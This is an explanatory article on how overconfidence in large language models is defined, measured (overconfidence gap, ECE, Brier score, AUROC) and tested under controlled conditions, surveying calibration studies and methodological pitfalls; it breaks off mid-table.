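# When Large Language Models Become Overconfident: Conditions, Failure Modes and How to Test for Them

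## What overconfidence means and how it is measured

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It can answer questions this way, and it can also indicate how likely each answer is to be right. A model is overconfident when its answers are right less often than it indicates.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize for work on neural networks and related methods. The model answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence, but the recipient was Michio Sugeno. Hinton won the award in 2014, so the answer was a near miss that few users would check.

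A single error like the Hinton answer is little evidence of overconfidence. If a model gives 93% confidence to each of a hundred answers and gets 93 right, its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, even though seven answers are wrong. We would need to check the other ninety-nine answers to know whether the Hinton answer was one of seven such errors or one of fifty. (A stated confidence of 100% is the exception, since a single error refutes it.) Overconfidence is therefore a property of a set of answers and has to be measured over one. Recent models are very overconfident on some sets. In *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of short factual questions from many languages and cultures, most models were right only 20–50% of the time on answers to which they gave more than 90% confidence.

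### Where the number comes from

Confidence means the probability a model gives, in one form or another, that its answer is correct. Testers get at it in several ways:

- Stated numbers: the tester asks for a probability and the model writes one, such as "85%". Papers often call this verbalized confidence.
- Words: the model writes "very likely" or "I'm not certain", and the tester has to decide what number the phrase stands for.
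- Token probabilities: a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question the tester reads off the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to sum to one. Without a list of options this is harder because, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out, the probability spreads over "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other phrasing of the same answer.
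- P(True): Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with a proposed answer, often one of the model's own, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability of "(A)" is the confidence.
- Agreement: the tester puts the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, drew ten answers per question and took the share that matched the most common one.

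These sources can disagree about the same answer, so a finding about one of them does not automatically hold for the rest.

The kind of model also matters. A base model has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with base models, while most people use only post-trained ones, so their results may not carry over. A reasoning model is a post-trained model that writes out its working before it answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes its output as a reasoning trace, then an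 answer, then a confidence. The confidence depends on all the text before it.

### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy at every level. The standard illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, 80 should be right. Formally,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

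No finite test can check this for every *p*, so testers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a calibrated model's points fall along the diagonal.

An invented set of ten answers is enough to work through the measures:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
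|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +15 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +20 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |
| All (mean 72%) | 10 | 6 | 60% | +12 points |

The bottom right cell is the overconfidence gap. Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i .$$

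A model is overconfident when its average stated confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from psychology. Across the paper's question sets, 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, a gap of 9 percentage points.

Ten answers are far too few for a real test. If the true accuracy is 60%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 15 percentage points, so a gap of 12 points could easily be due to chance.

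The gap can also miss errors, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. If a model assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and 50% to the other half, and gets 70% of each half right, its gap is zero even though it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the first half and underconfident by 20 on the second.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling, at least between bins, by dropping the signs:

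$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr| ,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers with mean confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_m$. For the ten answers, with one bin per confidence level, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16.

ECE drops the sign of each bin's error, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Reporting the two kinds of error separately fixes this. In the example, the overconfident bins contribute 0.14 and the underconfident bin contributes 0.02. ECE is their sum, 0.16, and the overconfidence gap is their difference, 0.12. *V-ECE* (2026) makes the same split for two-class predictions, and other papers could report it with little extra work.

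The split also shows why ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the gap, since ECE is the sum of two non-negative numbers and the gap is their difference. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019) prove a general version that does not depend on bins in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*. ECE equals the absolute value of the gap when every bin errs in the same direction. When Michael and colleagues tested models on estimating ages at death, Claude Haiku 3 had a gap of about 27 points and an ECE of 0.267, so practically all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 4's mean confidence on the same test was 4 points below its score, but a reader who saw only its ECE of 0.063 might think it was mildly overconfident.

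Wenger and colleagues use "overconfidence" differently, to mean the average confidence on wrong answers alone. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gives 75% to everything scores 0.75 on that measure, so a high score does not show that confidence is too high.

Unlike the overconfidence gap, ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Errors in opposite directions still cancel within a bin, so bins that are too wide hide miscalibration. Putting all ten answers into a single bin, for example, lowers ECE from 0.16 to 0.12, the same as the gap. Bins that are too narrow hold so few answers that chance differences look like miscalibration. Binning varies considerably between papers. Chhikara used bins 0.1 wide, Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Wenger and colleagues used a hundred bins after finding that 15 understated the error on some of their data. Michael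 and colleagues added an eleventh bin to the usual ten for answers at exactly 100%. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean very little.

### The Brier score and discrimination

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2 .$$

A right answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, where lower is better. The ten answers average 0.252, which is poor because a model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer scores 0.25, whatever its accuracy.

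What the Brier score measures is a mixture. With one bin per confidence level, it separates exactly into three terms, which statisticians call the Murphy decomposition:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability error is the weighted average of the squared differences between confidence and accuracy in each bin, here 0.027. Resolution measures how widely the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, here 0.015. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The score is reliability error minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.027 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.252. A model can improve its score by correcting its level of confidence or by better separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and the total does not show which it did.

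Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 5, and the two are tied in 8. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625.

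Changing the confidences while leaving the answers alone shows how independent these measures are:

| Confidence on the same ten answers | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | +12 points | 0.16 | 0.252 | 0.625 |
| Every value halved | −24 points | 0.24 | 0.288 | 0.625 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |

Halving every confidence value turns overconfidence into heavy underconfidence but doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. Grimbly notes that no strictly increasing adjustment changes AUROC.

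The bottom row is more troubling because it shows that a model can have an ECE of zero and no discrimination if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues and Grimbly both warn of this case. It even gets the best Brier score of the three, because the original confidences are too high, which worsens their score more than their discrimination improves it. Yet the uniform confidence doesn't show a user which four of the ten answers to distrust.

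*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the stated and internal confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. On clean images the model was 99% accurate and both kinds of confidence were high, so both were near the diagonal of a reliability diagram. But stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from errors (AUROC 0.49), while internal confidence was very good at it (AUROC 0.92).

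*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a milder case in text models. Stated confidence, an internal signal and agreement among repeated answers had ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to rank. ECE therefore gave no reason to prefer agreement, even though agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The questions differed somewhat between signals, which weakens the comparison.

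The gap is the natural first measure for a study of overconfidence because its sign distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. AUROC should be reported with it to show how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If a change to the prompt raises every confidence by ten points, the gap grows but the ranking stays the same, and a simple correction can fix the scores. If the change instead raises confidence to 95% for right and wrong answers alike, the ranking is lost and rescaling can't restore it.

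### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists measured overconfidence in people for decades before language models existed, but they did not all measure the same thing. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence in the literature.

Overestimation is thinking that one has done better than one has. A student who believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, but got three, has overestimated her score. Overplacement is thinking that one ranks higher than one does. A student overplaces himself if he thinks he came top of the class when half the class beat him. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. To test for it, researchers usually ask people for numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile, with ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time. People's ranges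 contain it less than half the time.

A person can be overconfident in one of these three senses and underconfident in another. Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their own performance on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others.

Nearly all tests of language models use some version of the question "how sure are you that this answer is correct?" This question cannot detect overplacement because it involves no comparison with others. It can detect overestimation and overprecision but cannot separate them, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. Moore and Healy illustrate this with a two-option question, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who was too sure that their answer was wrong would have to be too sure that the other option was right, and would then have chosen that option instead.

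Overprecision and underestimation can occur together over a whole test. For example, a student asked to estimate her total score and say how certain she is may be convinced that she failed an exam she passed. Michael and colleagues, whose study measured confidence on single questions, suggest asking language models for such whole-test estimates too. Testers don't yet do this routinely, so a positive overconfidence gap shows that a model is too confident in its individual answers, but not what it would predict about its total score.

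## How testing for conditions differs from reporting that models are overconfident

If a model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 12 points across a benchmark, a user has reason to discount its confidence a little. But the user can't tell from that average where to discount it most, and a developer can't tell what to change to shrink the gap. To find out, a tester has to vary the wording of the question, the answer options, the size of the model or some other feature, and see whether the gap changes. Any feature that a tester can vary while holding the rest fixed is a condition. A failure analysis varies conditions to find where and why overconfidence grows, while a trend report records how miscalibrated models are overall.

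### What the trend reports established

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of about 5%. A 110-layer network classified the photographs more accurately but had an ECE of 16.5%.

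They also found a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing which class has the highest one, so accuracy stays the same. On the 110-layer network, this cut ECE to 1.3%.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the language models T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated when they answered questions. The paper's answer was "a relatively emphatic no". A version of T5 trained for question answering was right 44% of the time on a hard multiple-choice set, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22.

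Kadavath and colleagues reported much more encouraging results. Their largest base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was badly inflated. The models mostly gave numbers between 80% and 100%, usually multiples of five, whether or not they were right. Average ECE over eight datasets ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and even GPT-4 had an average AUROC of only 0.63.

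"Language models are overconfident" is a poor summary of these papers. Kadavath and colleagues read token probabilities from base models, whereas Xiong and colleagues asked mostly post-trained models to state their confidence as a number. Both results can be true, and the difference between them suggests that overconfidence depends on conditions.

### Chhikara's claim to go further

In the short version of the paper, from February 2025, Chhikara describes earlier work as mainly reporting trends in miscalibration, and presents the paper's own contribution as insight into failure modes and the conditions that worsen overconfidence. For that version, Chhikara tested six models on one dataset of short factual questions, SimpleQA. The longer version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* covers nine models and three datasets, and its abstract omits the contrast with earlier work.

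Leaving it out was probably wise, because all four of the earlier papers had varied conditions too:

| Study | What it varied | What happened to calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Depth, width and two training techniques in image classifiers | Worse with more depth or width |
| Jiang and colleagues | 3 or 11 billion parameters; paraphrased answers; added Wikipedia text | Usually better with size; better with paraphrases and added text on multiple-choice sets |
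| Kadavath and colleagues | 800 million to 52 billion parameters; worked examples in the prompt; a "none of the above" option; RLHF | Better with size and examples; worse with "none of the above" and RLHF |
| Xiong and colleagues | Five ways of prompting for an answer and a confidence | Usually better than with the plainest prompt, with no consistent winner |

Some of these comparisons were well controlled. Guo and colleagues varied depth with width fixed, and width with depth fixed. They also proposed a mechanism in which training can still reduce a network's loss by increasing its confidence once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly, but they wrote that they could not claim causality. That seems right about the mechanism, though varying depth alone provides decent evidence that depth itself matters in those networks.

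Other comparisons were less controlled. Xiong and colleagues found that ECE fell from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the models differ in size, training data and post-training, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

The table also shows that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated while larger language models were better calibrated, a contrast Jiang and colleagues pointed out. A condition that matters in one kind of model therefore needs to be tested again in another.

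Chhikara was not the first to look for conditions, but the earlier papers mostly focused on the overall level of miscalibration or a method for reducing it. Jiang and colleagues had suggested moving from calibration over a whole dataset to something more fine-grained. Chhikara took up that kind of question and properly tested a condition by giving the same models the same questions with and without a list of answer options.

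### How an average hides failures

Suppose a model gives 75% confidence to every answer on a test of 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard:

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 75% | 95% | −20 points |
| Hard | 500 | 75% | 55% | +20 points |
| All | 1,000 | 75% | 75% | 0 |

Every answer falls in the same bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the pooled ECE is 0. The model is perfectly calibrated on the test by the formal definition, but it is overconfident by 20 points on the hard questions.

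The zero gap also depends on the mix of hard and easy questions. With 800 hard questions and 200 easy ones, accuracy would be 63% and the gap +12 points. With the proportions reversed, the gap would be −12 points. The model behaves the same way on each question in all three cases, so a pooled gap partly reflects which questions the benchmark's makers chose.

An AUROC of 0.5 would indicate a problem here, but the tester would have to split the results to find which questions cause it.

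Pooling also affects corrections for overconfidence. Jiang and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.35 on one group of datasets and applied it to another, where 1.13 would have been suitable. The higher temperature flattened the probabilities too much and turned overconfidence at the top of the scale into underconfidence.

Splitting results by dataset shows where calibration error is large, but not why. Xiong and colleagues report an ECE for GPT-4 of 0.085 on business ethics questions and 0.31 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average of 0.18 is not close to either. The two datasets differ in subject, answer format and the working they need, so any of these could explain the gap.

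### Varying one condition at a time

To find the cause of overconfidence, a tester specifies a condition before looking at the results and changes only that condition, keeping the questions, model and settings the same. The tester then reports confidence and accuracy separately for each side of the comparison.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, for example, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that left out the thing the question was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The answer key stayed the same. Among the questions the models tried to answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% for the complete form to 52.0% for the incomplete one.

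They also registered their hypotheses before scoring any responses. This matters because a tester who splits one benchmark twenty ways and tests each split at the usual 5% level should expect about one "condition" to appear by chance.

One of the registered hypotheses compared complete general-knowledge questions with incomplete specialist ones, so both the subject and the completeness of the question changed. The error rates were 28.9% and 67.2%. Specialist questions had an error rate 23 points higher than general ones overall, so the subject probably accounts for much of the 38-point difference. The difference between 39.1% and 52.0% is smaller but far more informative.

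Testers can study two conditions together by testing every combination of them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam in four versions, with or without a red herring and with or without a request to explain the answer. A tester can then estimate the effect of the red herring and check whether asking for an explanation changes it. Accuracy also had room to rise or fall, since without the red herring the models got 58.7% right on average, and single problems ranged from almost always solved to almost never solved. If every model had solved every problem, the test could only have detected conditions that lower accuracy.

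### Splitting the change into confidence and accuracy

A change in the overconfidence gap has exactly two parts:

$$\Delta\text{gap} = \Delta\text{confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}.$$

Invented numbers show why the parts matter:

| Case | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85% | 75% | +10 | |
| Accuracy falls, confidence stays | 85% | 60% | +25 | 0 − (−15) = +15 |
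| Confidence rises, accuracy stays | 95% | 75% | +20 | 10 − 0 = +10 |
| Both fall, confidence falls less | 80% | 60% | +20 | −5 − (−15) = +10 |

The bottom two rows have the same gap and the same change in the gap, yet they call for different repairs.

**Accuracy falls while confidence stays the same.** No adjustment based only on the confidence number can fix this, because 85% would have to become 75% in one condition and 60% in the other. The remedy is either to restore accuracy, for example by supplying missing information, or to detect the condition using other information and apply a separate correction when it holds.

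The same insensitivity can make a model look better calibrated. Xiong and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy considerably but hardly changed stated confidence, which stayed between 80% and 100%, so the gap between the two shrank. On GSM8K, GPT-4 reached 93.6% accuracy and gave 100% confidence to every answer, for a low ECE of 0.064. Because every answer had the same confidence, the scores couldn't help identify the 6.4% that were wrong. If GPT-4 kept giving 100% on harder problems, the gap would widen by as much as accuracy fell.

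**Confidence rises while accuracy stays the same.** In this case the model is no worse at the task, and the problem is how its confidence is produced. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed a model a question with an answer, placed either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer was identical both times, so its accuracy could not change. Yet confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 points with P(True) and 18 points with stated percentages. More knowledge would not help, so the natural remedy is to change how the model is asked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it.

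**Accuracy and confidence both fall, but confidence falls less.** Recalibration is most promising in this case because confidence at least moves in the right direction. In the table, a correction that turns 85% into 75% and 80% into 60% would remove the average gap in both conditions. A tester would still have to check it on new questions, since a correction that works for the averages can fail on individual answers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues that found this pattern, with overconfidence of 20 to 60 points.

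Some results do not fit neatly into one row. Sadi and colleagues measured hedging (phrases such as "I think" or "might") instead of a probability. They found that models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. They conclude that how uncertain models sound does not change when they guess.

That result covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show that confidence stayed the same overall. Hedging on right answers doubled, from 8.2% to 16.4%, and the share of all answers with a hedge rose from about 14% to 22%. Hedging therefore increased when information was missing, but the hedging code did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.56. A hedging rate is not a probability, so subtracting accuracy from it does not give a meaningful gap. The example still shows why the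 change in confidence should be measured across all answers, not just errors.

Some measures combine confidence and accuracy. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 models on what it calls dangerous overconfidence, meaning clinically risky errors made with high confidence. Rates were lowest when the prompt contained curated evidence, and much higher when models answered from memory or from retrieved documents. The main analysis used a threshold of 80% confidence, and the conditions ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

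A hospital choosing a system may want this rate. It is less useful to a developer, because it falls whether the model makes fewer risky errors or only becomes less confident in them.

### What to check before believing a difference

#### Difficulty

A difference in overconfidence between two conditions can come from question difficulty. If a model is more overconfident on law than on geography, for example, the law questions may simply be harder. Using the same questions in both conditions removes differences between questions, which are often very large. Sadi and colleagues estimate that if models had a 50% chance of answering one question correctly, they would have about a 94% chance on a question one standard deviation easier and about a 6% chance on a question one standard deviation harder.

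Pairing alone cannot show whether missing information has an effect beyond difficulty. Removing Geronimo's name makes the question harder, and harder questions may widen the gap whatever made them hard. A tester would also need complete questions that the model gets wrong as often as the incomplete ones. Matching difficulty in this way also helps when pairing is impossible or imperfect, and Grimbly used it to compare languages.

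#### Chance level

Answer options raise accuracy by making guesses more likely to be correct. A model that can answer 40% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest scores 40% with no options and 55% with four, because a quarter of its guesses are correct. If its confidence stays the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks by 15 points solely because of guessing.

In one analysis, Kadavath and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling accuracy so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, which turns the 55% back into 40%. Rescaled accuracy is useful for comparing models' knowledge, but the gap should still be calculated from raw accuracy, because a lucky guess counts as a right answer and a calibrated model's confidence would include the chance of guessing correctly.

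Answer options also set a minimum for some kinds of confidence. When a tester rescales the probabilities of four option letters to sum to one, the top option always has at least 25%.

#### Unanswered and discarded questions

A condition can change how often models attempt an answer. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When questions were incomplete, wrong answers fell from 38.5% to 34.5% of all prompts but rose from 39.1% to 52.0% of attempted answers. Both calculations are correct, but reporting only one would mislead readers.

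The models also attempted different sets of questions in the two conditions, so it helps to look only at the 469 cases where a model answered both forms. In 97 of these the model was right on the complete question and wrong on the incomplete one, and in 20 it was the other way round, a fall in accuracy of about 16 points. Chhikara's short version has the same problem, since unanswered rates reached 33%.

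How graders label a non-answer matters as much. The human raters in Sadi and colleagues' study marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later audit relabelled 247 replies, 238 of them to incomplete questions. If all 238 had counted as errors, the error rate on incomplete questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%. The two raters had agreed very well because both made the same mistake.

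Changing the format can also break a question. Fourteen of the 142 questions came from a multiple-choice test and referred to options the models never saw, with phrases such as "which of the following". A model's failure on such a question reveals little about its knowledge.

#### The automatic judge

When models answer in their own words, testers often have another language model judge whether each answer matches the answer key. The judge's errors distort the measured gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose true accuracy is 60%, and the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. Measured accuracy is then 54.8%, which makes the gap look about 5 points larger than it is.

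A constant error of this kind would partly cancel when the tester compares two conditions. A judge that errs more in one condition than in the other is more dangerous. This can easily happen when one condition uses free answers, which a judge must interpret, and the other uses multiple-choice answers, which need only a matching letter.

Chhikara checked the judge on 100 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, which is good agreement after accounting for chance (1 is perfect). But kappa does not show whether the disagreements lean towards rejecting correct answers, and 100 responses are too few to rule out a difference of several points between conditions. Chhikara also reports results with a different judge, which is a useful further check.

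#### Numbers in the prompt

Many prompts include examples of the output format with confidence values filled in. Chhikara's examples used 91, 25, 87, 81 and 66. A model may report confidences close to those in the examples whatever the question, just as people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

Even if both conditions use the same examples, the pull can hold confidence in place while accuracy falls, artificially producing the first pattern in the table above. An easy way to check for this is to rerun part of the test with different numbers, and again with none.

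#### Sampling error

An agent that completes 35 of 100 tasks has a measured success rate of 35%, with a 95% margin of about 9 points either way:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.093.$$

The margin of error grows to about 13 points for the difference in accuracy between two separate sets of 100 such tasks, so an apparent 10-point effect could easily be due to chance.

Pairing usually narrows this. For each question $i$, the tester computes confidence minus outcome in both conditions and takes the difference:

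$$d_i = (c_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{new}}) - (c_i^{\text{old}} - z_i^{\text{old}}).$$

The change in the gap is the average of the $d_i$, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This formula works when each question contributes one pair. If five models answer the same 142 questions, the results are not 710 independent observations, because a badly worded question can lead all five to answer wrongly. Sadi and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole questions when they compared general and specialist questions. They found a 38-point difference, with a 95% interval from 23 to 52 points.

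ECE needs extra care in small groups. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) warns that ECE estimates can be strongly biased. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to ten answers, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, just by chance. A rare question type can therefore look worse calibrated than a common one only because it has fewer questions. The gap is a safer measure for comparing small groups because chance errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

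## Asking a model for its confidence

A tester has to decide how to ask for confidence before choosing questions or models, because the method can change the measured gap between confidence and accuracy by more than 10 points, even when the answers are the same. Testers often ask the model to state its confidence as a number, since this doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities.

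### How a model produces a stated number

When a model writes "Confidence: 85%", it generates the "85" like any other text, so the number need not match the probability the model assigned to its answer.

The number does have a basis in the model's internal activity, though. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced it in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They copied the model's internal activity from the line break just after a low-confidence answer to the line break just after a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. A model processes text in order, so activity at that line break cannot depend on a request for confidence that comes later. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate its answer automatically and retrieve that evaluation when asked. The evaluation also explained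 variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not.

Other work suggests that a model's stated confidence leaves out much of what the network encodes about whether an answer is correct. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where stated confidence was near chance. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy and stated confidence correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in a network's activity, so a change along one barely affects the other. These results are compatible with Gemma's, because stated confidence can reflect a real internal evaluation and still not use the best information available in the network.

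### Why the numbers are round and high

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on about 3,100 questions. Each model's three most common values made up 78–92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and got 79% of those right.

Round numbers remained common on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five 77% of the time. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models' ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading out. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering at round numbers to how often those numbers appear in training text. Their analysis of token probabilities fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because they did not vary the training text.

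Their exact figures deserve some caution because real data are rarely so regular. For all six models, the gap between the confidence value the model gives most often and its accuracy at that value rises by exactly 4 points from the first dataset to the second, and by another 4 to the third. But the clustering is well established, because Xiong and colleagues saw it in 2023 and *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found it again on science questions.

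Wang and colleagues call the distribution of confidence values a model produces before any training aimed at its confidence the "confidence prior". They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the models also gave high confidence to wrong answers.

Training a model with rewards for good calibration only partly fixes this. Suppose the model writes confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and let $\eta_i$ be the raw score behind that probability. If writing the value earns an expected reward $u_i$, and the average reward is $J$, then the training signal for that value is

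$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

If the model writes "40%" only once in a thousand answers, the training push towards 40% is a thousand times weaker, however suitable 40% would be. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly moved between a few high values. Fine-tuning the model first on examples spread evenly across the whole range of confidence improved both calibration and discrimination under all five reward schemes they tried.

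### Words, "I don't know" and numbers

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) compared three ways of expressing uncertainty, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode off. The test used 450 very short stories, such as one about a stamp hidden in a yellow, white or black case. The stamp is certainly in the yellow case if the story rules out white and black, but only possibly there if it rules out black alone. Whether the answer is certain follows logically from each story, so the test doesn't depend on the model's factual knowledge.

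The model expressed certainty in all 150 certain stories. In the 300 uncertain ones, its errors depended heavily on the format:

| Format | Wrongly certain | Errors fixed by boosting uncertainty features |
|---|---|---|
| Words ("is" or "might be") | 14% | about 94% |
| Option to reply "I don't know" | 27% | 37% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 0.4% |

The right-hand column comes from an experiment by Mazzaccara and colleagues, who used a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Certainty was the default, supported by a broad set of features active in both kinds of story, whereas uncertainty depended on a small dedicated set. Switching off 20 uncertainty features cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero, while switching off 20 certainty features changed nothing. Boosting the uncertainty features corrected nearly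 all the errors the model made in words but only 1 of the 241 it made in numbers, because in those cases it already gave the score "5" an average probability of 0.95.

The 14% leaves out 61 replies in which the model listed the possibilities or repeated the story. The numeric scoring counted a 4 out of 5 as uncertain, and a stricter rule would have made the 80% higher. A more serious problem is that the model gave its score without first writing an answer, so a "5" might sometimes have meant certainty that the question could not be settled. The prompts also differed in other ways, including the opening words supplied for the model's reply, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

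In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that models expressed uncertainty in numbers about as well as in words, or better. Words also have to be converted into probabilities. Tian and colleagues first used the probabilities that 123 people gave each phrase in a survey, then replaced them with the model's actual accuracy for each phrase on other questions. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, this replacement cut GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.166 to 0.064 without any change in the model's wording.

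### Whether the number tells right answers from wrong

In a study published in October 2026, Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested stated confidence on an unusual task. Three students had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models had to match each answer to its writer, a male of 17, a female of 28 or a male of 45, and give a confidence for each match. Lee scored 3,225 responses from 1,075 sessions. The accuracy, confidence and gap below come from the plainest prompt, and the correlations pool four versions of the matching task:

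| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 | +0.12 |
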